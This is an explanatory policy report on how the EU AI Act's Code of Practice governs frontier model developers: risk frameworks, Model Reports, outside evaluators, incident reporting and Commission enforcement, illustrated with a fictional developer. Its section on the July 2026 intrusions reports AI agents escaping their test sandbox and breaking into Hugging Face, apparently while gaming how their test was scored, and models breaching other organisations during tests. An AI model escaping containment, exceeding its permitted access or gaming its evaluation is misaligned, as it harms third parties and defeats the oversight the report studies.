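| What happens when a threshold is crossed | Extra safeguards that depend on the threshold; firm promises to delay depend partly on competitors | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical; OpenAI may adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections | The signatory reassesses the risks and proceeds only if it finds them acceptable |
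| Security level | ASL-3 for models past the lower weapons threshold | Security controls, with illustrative examples | Protection against insiders and at least a well-equipped, non-state hacking team |
| Who may change the document | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI | The signatory, which must explain the change to the AI Office |

### Frameworks written for regulators

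At least two signatories have published separate frameworks for legal purposes. Anthropic issued its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. The company describes it as its framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and for "other regulatory requirements". It covers all four of the Code's compulsory risks and has tiers for assessing them, including cyber and manipulation risks, for which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists no thresholds.

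The compliance framework has the broader list, but it is not stronger in every respect. Anthropic reserves the Responsible Scaling Policy for what it considers best practice, including where that goes beyond the law. This is the background to Nathan Calvin's complaint about the compliance framework.

OpenAI is more explicit about the EU. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the company keeps under the Code.

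The new document adds harmful manipulation to the risks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and treats loss of control more broadly. It has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. In biology, the second and third tiers closely match the older High and Critical thresholds, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. OpenAI therefore seems to have restated much of its existing system in the Code's terms instead of designing a new one.

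In its summary, OpenAI gives no tiers for manipulation and says its approach is still exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release works better for this risk than testing a model beforehand, because much of the harm comes from organised campaigns. Monitoring may work better, but Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for all four risks, and Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of each. Unless the full version that goes to the AI Office has more detail, OpenAI has not met this part of the Code.

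OpenAI's tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. The company explains that much of the knowledge needed for nuclear weapons is classified and that materials such as enriched uranium are hard to get. It says it will keep working on nuclear and radiological risks with national security bodies. The Code accepts substitute tests for classified material, so a signatory does not need access to real weapon designs.

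OpenAI's framework also covers internal use more narrowly than the Code does. OpenAI applies the processes in its summary to models it has released, and "in some cases" to internal models that might evade oversight. The Code's Measure 4.2 covers a model's development and use as well as its sale. The difference matters because internal use can affect other organisations, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

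Other signatories may have unpublished EU frameworks. The Code requires a published summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks, and companies can remove sensitive details. Companies can also combine their legal and voluntary rules in a single document, so that outsiders would not have to work out which of two promises applied to a particular model. METR (2025) has written an example of a safety framework that marks which parts come from the Code or the Act.

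### A model reaches a cyber threshold

Alder, the imaginary American developer that signed the Code, has nearly finished a new model. In tests, the model carries out complete attacks on reasonably well-defended networks without human help. This capability matches the second cyber tier in OpenAI's summary, and the example assumes that Alder uses the same tier.

If Alder had only a company framework like the Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group would review the results and recommend safeguards. It might propose filters for most customers and full access for a few security firms that want to find weaknesses before criminals do. Alder's leadership would decide. The framework would require the safeguards before release, but Alder could keep training the model and using it internally in the meantime.

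If a competitor then released an equally capable model without filters, and Alder's framework had a clause like OpenAI's, Alder could loosen its own requirements as long as it confirmed the change in risk and announced that it had loosened them. No public authority would have to see the test results. If Alder's leadership ignored the safety group, employees might object and the press might find out, but the framework would give no outsider the power to intervene.

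Under the Code, the decision goes through more steps:

1. Alder's framework already defines the tier, lists the safeguards it would need and estimates when a model will get there. The AI Office has a copy.
2. Quick tests during training show that the model is approaching the tier. Alder has to respond if it can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, even though the model is months from release.
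3. Alder carries out a full assessment. Its testers use the tools that a capable criminal group would have and a version of the model that does not refuse requests. They also attack the proposed filters.
4. Alder decides that releasing the model without restrictions would be unacceptable. It limits full access to vetted security firms, adds monitoring and strengthens the protection of the weights.
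5. It assesses the risks again, this time with the safeguards in place. It also considers its own use of the model, since an agent with these abilities could attack other companies from inside Alder's network.
6. If Alder now finds the risks acceptable, it may proceed. It has to give the AI Office its reasons and the conditions under which they would no longer hold.

Under its own framework, OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. A company following the Code could well have done the same, so the public might see the same release either way. The Code would mainly affect the evidence behind the decision, which a regulator could examine, and what Alder may do with the model before release.

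It is less certain what happens if Alder keeps the model out of Europe altogether. In April 2026 Anthropic was discussing its models with the Commission, including cyber models not yet available in the EU. Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying the Code obliges signatories to address risks from services that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

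The Code's wording supports him, because a signatory's framework must take account of the models the signatory is developing or using as well as those it sells. But the Code exists to help companies show compliance with the Act, and the Act's duties may not cover a model that never reaches the EU market. Alder would have promised to assess such a model, and the Commission could ask it to keep that promise. It is much more doubtful that the Commission could fine Alder for refusing.

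### What the AI Office can contest

Alder sets the cyber tier itself, and the Code gives the AI Office no power to approve it in advance or replace it. The Office can still argue that the tier is too vague to measure, that there is no higher tier left to reach, or that the safety margin is too small. A phrase such as Alder's "reasonably well-defended" would need a definition that two testers could apply with the same result.

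The Office can also look at how Alder applied the tier. The tests may have been too easy, the filters may have failed against a determined attacker, or Alder may have left out a safeguard that its own framework called for. These objections are easier to prove than an objection to how much risk Alder accepts, because the Office can check test results and records.

But the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act to penalise Alder. A badly chosen tier could be evidence that Alder had not properly assessed and reduced systemic risks under Article 55. Alder could reply that the Code let it choose the tier and that it had given its reasons. The Commission would then need to explain why those reasons were inadequate, which requires staff who understand cyberattacks as well as Alder's experts do.

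There is a good case for letting companies set the tiers, because they know their models best and a level written into law in 2025 might have been out of date a year later, as many people say of the compute threshold. However, all twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, so the Code's requirement for measurable tiers is probably its most useful addition to company practice.

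Unlike outside critics of the voluntary frameworks, the AI Office receives unredacted frameworks from all the signatories with systemic-risk models and can compare them. If most signatories restrict a model to vetted users at a certain level of cyber capability and Alder does not, the Office can ask Alder to explain the difference. The comparison would be much less useful if every company chose the same lenient tier.

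## Model reports, outside evaluation and incident reporting

A company's framework describes what it plans to do. The AI Office learns what the company did with a particular model mostly from the Model Report, due when the model goes on sale, and from incident reports, due within days of serious harm. Two events in 2026 tested these reporting requirements before the Commission had any power to enforce them. In April, Anthropic announced a model with unusual hacking ability and withheld it from the public. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during testing.

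### What a Model Report contains (Commitment 7)

A Model Report covers one model, or several if the company's work on one makes no sense without the others. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list what the company has to include:

- how the model works, how the company trained it and what instructions it should follow
- how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or test other models
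- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail
- all test results that matter for understanding the risks, and how testers obtained them
- the safeguards and their known limits
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months
- discoveries that could change the risks more widely, such as a much cheaper training method

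The company must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and supply more if the AI Office asks for them. A company that chose its own samples might pick the ones in which the model behaved best. Samples can also show whether a model that completes 42% of a set of cyber exercises was unable to do the rest or refused to try, which can't be determined from the score alone.

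The company must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market, but it doesn't need the Office's approval and can release the model on the day it submits the report. In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) points out that EU law usually doesn't leave critical release decisions about medicines and aircraft to private companies, and he proposes prior authorisation for systemic-risk models too.

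If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 more business days to send most of the report, provided that it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and any wider discoveries. The interim version doesn't have to include test results, so a popular model could have millions of users for three weeks before the Office sees them.

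The company may not black out anything in the Office's copy unless a national security law requires it. That exception could matter for American developers, because the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in 2026.

A signatory must update the report when it has good reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because of a serious incident, a near miss or a new testing method that exposes flaws in the old results. If the company changes the model in a way that undermines the case, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change. For each of its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or the model is no riskier than one already known to be safe.

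Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer that signed the Code, releases a model on 1 March and wants to let it operate a customer's computer from May. If that ability materially changes the risks, Alder has to reassess them and update the report before switching the ability on. If the model changes only in minor ways, the next report is due by 1 September.

### What the public sees (Commitment 10)

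As with frameworks, a signatory has to publish a summary of its Model Report only if this is necessary to manage systemic risks. The summary describes the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in broad terms. A signatory does not have to publish a summary for a model that is no riskier than a known safe one.

The company is the first to judge whether publishing a summary is necessary. It would be hard to argue that publication is unnecessary for a leading model, because companies that build on the model and researchers who look for its weaknesses cannot manage risks they don't know about. But the Code sets no deadline for the summary, so a late one would be difficult to challenge.

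Commitment 10 also requires signatories to keep detailed, unpublished descriptions of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must give these records to the AI Office on request.

Most large developers were already publishing "system cards" or "model cards" before the Code, usually on the day of a release. These describe a model's abilities, the tests it went through and the risks its developer found. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the companies' public documents with the Code's third draft, measure by measure. Such documents can overlap a good deal with a Model Report, but the terms on which a company writes them are different:

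| | Voluntary system card | Model Report | Public summary under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Anyone | The AI Office | Anyone |
| Contents | The company decides | The Code lists them | Main results and safeguards, in broad terms |
| Deadline | None, though usually the release date | The release date, or up to 15 business days later with an interim version | None |
| Omissions | Whatever the company prefers | Only what national security law requires | Sensitive commercial and security details |
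| Examples from tests | Optional | At least five random samples per relevant test | Optional |
| Updates | Optional | After material changes, and every six months for the most capable models | When the Model Report changes, if necessary for managing the risks |

A company can be more candid in a system card than any regulator requires. In its card for Mythos Preview, quoted in CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, Anthropic called it "alarming" that the world was heading for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. But readers of a system card cannot tell which results the company left out.

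### The rule on outside evaluators

Before a company releases a systemic-risk model, independent external evaluators must test it in addition to the company's own staff. The Code lets a company skip outside testing only if the model is no riskier than a known safe one, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. A public call open for 20 business days would count as a proper search. A company that finds no evaluators must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and must explain the gap in its Model Report.

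The exception for companies that look for an outside evaluator and fail to find one is easy to defend while few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks. But a company could also use it as an excuse after offering too little time or access for any competent evaluator to accept. The Office would have to check the terms of the offer as well as how long it stayed open.

Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, protect information properly and have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. The Code does not forbid developers from paying them. Anthropic's fees would probably not make a consultancy as large as Accenture dependent on it, though it is harder to say whether their joint business group creates a conflict of interest. A small nonprofit that earned most of its income from one developer would have more trouble meeting the independence requirement.

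After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for selecting them. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions. It also may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days, except in rare cases such as a finding that would increase the risk.

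The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI invited in autumn 2026 can see more of a company's internal work than the Code requires. However, these arrangements depend on what each company agreed to, and the Code's rule applies to every signatory with a systemic-risk model.

None of the evaluators has to be European or work for a public authority. A company could satisfy the rule by giving its model to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, without letting anyone in the EU test it. The AI Office would get the evaluators' reports, if confidentiality agreements allowed, but not the model.

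### Which incidents count as serious (Commitment 9)

Under Article 55, providers must report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
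- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code has no definition of its own, but it sets deadlines for signatories. These run from when the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

| Harm | First report due within | Listed in the Act's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
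| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days | Not as a separate harm |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Yes |

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It sends a final report, with an analysis of the causes, no later than 60 days after the incident is resolved.

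For example, a criminal group might use Alder's model to destroy a Spanish hospital's control systems on 1 May. If Alder learned of its model's role on 10 May, the first report would be due by 12 May and an update by 9 June. If Alder resolved the incident on 30 June, the final report would be due by 29 August.

A company could gain time by not looking for incidents, so the Code requires signatories to check sources such as media and police reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell users and business customers how to report problems. Signatories must keep incident records for at least five years.

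The duty to report incidents in the cybersecurity row is open to legal dispute. The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting a serious breach, but the Act does not include such a breach in its list of harms, and the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. A company could argue that it must report a breach only if it seriously harms property, exposes personal data in violation of EU law or causes another listed harm. The AI Office could reply that the deadline implies a duty to report, and that the Code calls for an interpretation that serves its purpose. The Office has the better reading of the Code, but it would have a weaker case for fining a company under the Act over a breach with no other serious consequence.

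DLA Piper notes wide criticism of the definition's vague terms, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but only for high-risk systems. Two months later it published a reporting template for systemic-risk models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). A template helps a company write a report but does not help it decide whether one is required.

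A company doesn't have to file an incident report for a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If the near miss undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable, the company should update its Model Report, but the update can take much longer to reach the Office than an incident report would.

### Claude Mythos Preview and European access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release it publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems first, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

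The UK's AI Security Institute published its own tests within six days. CMS reports that Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The AI Office had no access. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that month that it had "received certain information" from Anthropic. He did not say in those remarks what the information was, so they do not show whether the Office had a Model Report.

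The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times by mid-May, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a European Parliament committee that the Office had analysed Anthropic's cyber model and found "significant capabilities", but that its talks with the company had not led to access. The following week, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new cyber model and began contacting member states, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

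Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's economy minister and a deputy prime minister, also asked for access to Mythos in early May, so that Europe would not be a second-class region. At the start of June, Anthropic included ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in an expansion of Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in some 15 countries. El Periódico's *España ya tiene acceso a Mythos, la IA de Anthropic* (2026) then reported, citing government sources, that Spain had access.

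That claim was probably premature. El Periódico describes Spain's access as an extension of the invitation to the EU and mentions no separate agreement. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites an ENISA source who said the access was not yet confirmed. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share the model. On 1 July, after a US export ban, the Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports. Spain therefore seems to have had an invitation in June but no usable access to the model.

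ENISA finally received a later model, Mythos 5, in September. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the agency was testing it but would not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. According to an unnamed source, the British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

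ENISA's access is useful for defending European networks, but the AI Office, not ENISA, supervises model providers. In July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to obtain some frontier models, including Mythos. The Commission had promised a plan for more orderly access.

### Whether a restricted release counts as placing on the market

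Anthropic had to submit a Model Report for Mythos Preview to the AI Office only if it had placed the model on the EU market. The Act defines this as the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. It sets no minimum number of customers, so one European company using Mythos Preview in its business would probably be enough.

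In April the case was uncertain. The 12 main partners were American, but three of them, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, have large operations in Europe. If their European staff used the model, the Commission could argue that Anthropic had supplied it there. That argument would mostly fail if Anthropic blocked use from the EU.

CMS suggests that Anthropic could also have relied on the exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exemption seems a poor fit for Glasswing, because the partners were using Mythos to find flaws in their own working software, which is closer to ordinary use than to helping Anthropic finish a prototype.

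The June expansion strengthened the case, at least in principle. A European bank or energy company that received the model under Glasswing would be using it commercially, even if it paid nothing. ENISA is a less convincing example, because a public agency that tests a model for defence is not an ordinary customer. Because of the American restrictions, it is unclear how many of the invited organisations in the EU received the model.

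The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that existing law mostly covers the problem, but that depends on whether Anthropic had placed the model on the European market. Duties that begin during training apply only if the company plans to launch in Europe. Such plans are hard for outsiders to prove and can change when the company's own government imposes export limits.

The Commission could have designated Mythos as a systemic-risk model but did not. Designation would have settled which rules applied to the model once Anthropic sold it in Europe, but would not itself have placed the model on the market.

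Anthropic signed the Code, which requires signatories to assess the risks of models they have not yet released. But signatories have to send the Office a Model Report only when they put a model on the market, so Anthropic could have been required to assess the risks of Mythos Preview without having to send the Office the results. Even a complete Model Report would not have let European officials run the model themselves.

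The April announcement did not require an incident report either, because Anthropic announced no harm that met the Act's definition of a serious incident. Mythos's demonstrated ability to cause serious harm is, however, a reason to assess the risk.

### The July intrusions

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records that on 20 July the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

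Early accounts, including The Next Web's, said the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have focused more on how the test was scored. By its count, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that harmful code from one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems.

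The Hugging Face intrusion closely fits the Code's description of a serious cybersecurity breach. The agents ran on two models, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol. The intrusion happened during a test, but Commitment 9 still applies because it covers a model's whole life. The Act's definition does not require the victim to be in Europe.

Under the Act alone, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion if the damage to Hugging Face's systems was serious enough to count as harm to property, or if the agents exposed personal data in breach of EU law. Hugging Face is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, and the intrusion caused no known deaths, so neither of those grounds for reporting is likely to apply. The same questions arise for the three break-ins in Anthropic's cases, which were smaller and less well documented.

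OpenAI's first report was due on 25 July if the five-day limit applied, or on 4 August under the 15-day limit for harm to property or fundamental rights. Anthropic's deadlines are harder to work out because they depend on when it learned of the break-ins, not when they happened. The gap of more than three months between the earliest test and the disclosure is not in itself a breach, but it raises the question of how well Anthropic was monitoring its tests.

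It is not publicly known whether either company met its deadlines. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained about the OpenAI case that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But the Code requires companies to send incident reports to the AI Office, not to members of parliament, so OpenAI may still have reported on time. Commissioner Virkkunen said in November that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. This suggests that at least some reports were late or missing, though her remarks, as ECO reported them, did not show which ones.

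### Duties without powers

In the first year the duties applied, the Commission could not formally demand documents, order corrections or impose fines. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) calls that year a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office.

The arrangement was reasonable for companies that wanted to cooperate, but when a company held back, the Office could only ask again. In May, LaCasse reports, Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August, which was an admission that it could not do so yet.

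In July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, called Europe's response to the Hugging Face intrusion "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Within days, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of very expensive models to keep the ability to shut them down.

The Commission's powers began on 2 August, a week after OpenAI's five-day limit would have expired. If the Commission fined OpenAI for missing that limit, the company could object that no penalty applied at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case against a company that still had not reported in August, because the failure would have continued after fines became possible. In November the Commission was still questioning both companies about escaped agents.

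### Confidential or public reports

The main argument for confidentiality is that companies report sooner and more fully if a report does not immediately become a news story or evidence in a lawsuit. A first report is due before the company understands what happened, so it will contain some wrong guesses. It may also describe a weakness that other attackers could still use. The Code therefore puts information for the AI Office under the Act's confidentiality rules and states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this principle with EU data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but expresses doubt that it will hold in practice.

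The argument for publication is that confidentiality also shields companies that report late and regulators that do nothing. Nobody outside the companies and the Commission can tell whether OpenAI met its deadline in July. Other developers run similar tests and need to know how agents escape from them, as do the owners of systems that might be affected next. Commitment 9 does not require the company to warn them, and it requires reports to national authorities only "as applicable", so a Spanish agency cannot count on getting a copy.

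Most of what the public knows about the July intrusions comes from the companies and from METR. This is evidence against the fear that publication would stop companies from being open, although OpenAI had little choice about disclosure once Hugging Face had announced the attack.

The two aims conflict less if publication comes later. A company could report in confidence within the Code's deadlines and publish an account once it had repaired the weakness. The Code already takes this approach with outside evaluators, whose findings a company can normally keep from publication for no more than 30 business days. Even if companies were not required to publish such accounts, the AI Office could publish the number of incident reports it receives, the types of harm they cover and the number that arrive late, without naming a company or describing an attack.

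## How the European Commission enforces the duties

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can fine model providers and require them to answer its questions, open their models to testing and reduce risks that it considers too high. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the duties on models, and the AI Office carries out this enforcement. National authorities can ask the Commission to act when they need help with their own cases. For instance, a Spanish authority investigating a hiring tool might need information about the American model inside it.

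Suppose the AI Office suspects that Alder, the imaginary American developer that signed the Code, protects its model's weights badly. The Act gives the Commission these options:

| Step | What triggers it | What Alder can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Any question the Office has | Alder can decline to take part |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs documents or answers to assess compliance | Whether the information is necessary for that purpose |
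| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Earlier answers were insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigation | Whether either condition is met, how much access is justified and who does the testing |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | A breach of Article 53 or 54, or an evaluation that raises serious concern about a systemic risk | The breach, or the findings of the evaluation |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | Whether a milder measure would do |
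| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal to cooperate | The facts, the company's fault and the amount |

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can fine a breach without having evaluated the model, and it can investigate a systemic risk without first requesting information. Only when it evaluates a model to check compliance must it wait until the information it requested has proved insufficient.

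### Dialogue first

The AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025. The European Commission calls them "a first tool of choice" and said before August that it would continue them and, if anything, intensify them. It reserves its formal powers for when dialogue is not enough.

Dialogue is quick, and engineers may explain things in a meeting that their lawyers would cut from a written answer. But it did not work well with the most important companies while the AI Office had no enforcement powers. Bertuzzi reported in March 2026 that, according to an AI Office official, some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, even the summary of training data, which the Act already required them to publish.

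The Act also lets the Office open a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting information, access to a model or corrective measures. Before asking for access, for example, the Office can use the dialogue to find out how the company tests its model internally. The Office can skip the dialogue, so a company cannot use it to delay a formal request.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and list the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible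 for what they write.

Alder could object that a question has nothing to do with compliance, for instance if the Office asked about its pricing plans. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the Act's statement that the Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions under the Act. But a simple letter might not count as a decision. Alder might then have to refuse to answer and challenge the resulting fine to get a ruling on whether the question was lawful.

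### Evaluating a model

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or other technical means, including source code. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate the model.

Testers using an API could see whether Alder's model helps with a cyberattack, but they would learn almost nothing about how Alder protects the weights. The outcome of an evaluation can therefore depend on the type of access. The Commission's implementing regulation covers the technical means of access, the selection of experts and the procedure for fines. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates the regulation to 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's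 powers began.

Under the draft that the Commission published in March, access could include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The Commission could also make a provider switch off logs of what the testers did. Otherwise the provider could use the logs to study the Office's tests and train its next model to pass them.

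Under the draft, the AI Office could demand access similar to an employee's from any provider, if the Office met the conditions for an evaluation. Critics say OpenAI's outside assessors lack this kind of access.

Alder could argue that its written answers were sufficient, which would block an evaluation of its compliance. An evaluation that investigates a systemic risk would be harder to block because it doesn't depend on those earlier answers.

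A company could also object to the experts chosen to test its model. Under the draft, the Commission would have to consider shared ownership, management, staff and contracts when judging an expert's independence. That is sensible, but few organisations can test frontier models, and some of the best, such as METR and Apollo Research, now have agreements with the developers. The Commission may therefore have to choose between experts who know a company well and experts with no ties to it.

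### Corrective measures and withdrawal

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request three kinds of measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which do not deal with safety. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are formally requests, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

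The first kind of measure does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety and security duties. If Alder failed to publish its training summary, the Commission could tell it to do so. But if Alder protected its weights badly, the Commission would have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern before it could require better protection. The Commission could fine Alder without an evaluation for breaching Article 55, but a fine does not specify what the company has to fix.

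The Commission could try to avoid the evaluation requirement by restricting the model, because the Act attaches no separate condition to that measure. Alder would reply that if the Commission needs an evaluation before it can demand stronger safeguards, it should also need one before it can take the model off the market. A court might well agree, unless the danger was urgent. In most safety cases, then, the Commission will need an evaluation that stands up to challenge, and the AI Office needs enough skilled people to produce one.

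A provider of a systemic-risk model can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by changing their conduct without a formal finding against them.

For Alder, that might mean promising to encrypt its weights and let an outside firm check the work. Alder would avoid a finding that it broke the law, and the Office would get the improvement sooner. But Article 101 does not list a broken commitment among the grounds for a fine, so to fine Alder, the Commission would have to show that it had also breached the Act or ignored a requested measure.

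### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets one ceiling:

**maximum fine = 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher**

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €300 million, 3% is only €9 million, so the maximum is €15 million. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

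The year used to measure turnover matters when a developer is growing fast. If turnover rose from €6 billion to €20 billion, the maximum fine would rise from €180 million to €600 million. For a start-up, €15 million could be more than it earns in a year, and Article 101 sets no lower maximum for small companies. However, the Commission must take account of proportionality, the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the company has made, including those in the Code.

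The same maximum fine applies to obstruction. A company with an entirely safe model could still be fined up to €600 million for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. Article 101 does not contain the lower maximum that Christoph gives for these cases, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures match a different rule, described by Mondaq, for AI system providers that mislead national authorities or certification bodies.

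A high maximum fine for obstruction makes sense because the Commission depends on the company for most of its evidence. If the fine for hiding a bad test result were much lower than the fine for the breach it revealed, a company might prefer to hide it. The Act is less clear about what happens if a company pays the fine and still refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as the company refuses, but it sets no rate for them and expressly authorises only fines.

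### The provider's defence

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it respond. Under the March draft, the company would have at least 14 days to reply in writing. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) notes that the reply could not exceed 50 pages and that an annex to the draft prescribed the font size and margins. Supporting evidence could go in annexes to the reply, which would not normally count towards the limit.

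The 14-day minimum is short for a dispute that could cost €600 million and depend on thousands of test results, but the Commission could allow more time. The draft also gave the company access to the documents cited in the findings, with other firms' business secrets removed. A provider accused of falling behind its competitors on security might need those secrets to defend itself. The draft partly addressed this by letting the Commission grant wider access on terms it set.

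Article 94 also protects companies when the authority takes other measures. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that these protections come from Article 18 of the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which covers products from toys to machinery. The authority must give its exact grounds and tell the company how to appeal. Before acting, it must normally give the company at least ten working days to present its case, but it can skip this step if the matter is too urgent.

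The draft also contained a stronger emergency power, which would have let the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it found a prima facie breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. If the final regulation kept that clause, a company could argue that it exceeds Article 101, which covers only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fine proceedings. A power to block a product is hard to describe as a safeguard for its provider. The Commission could respond that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the clause only lets it act in time to prevent the damage.

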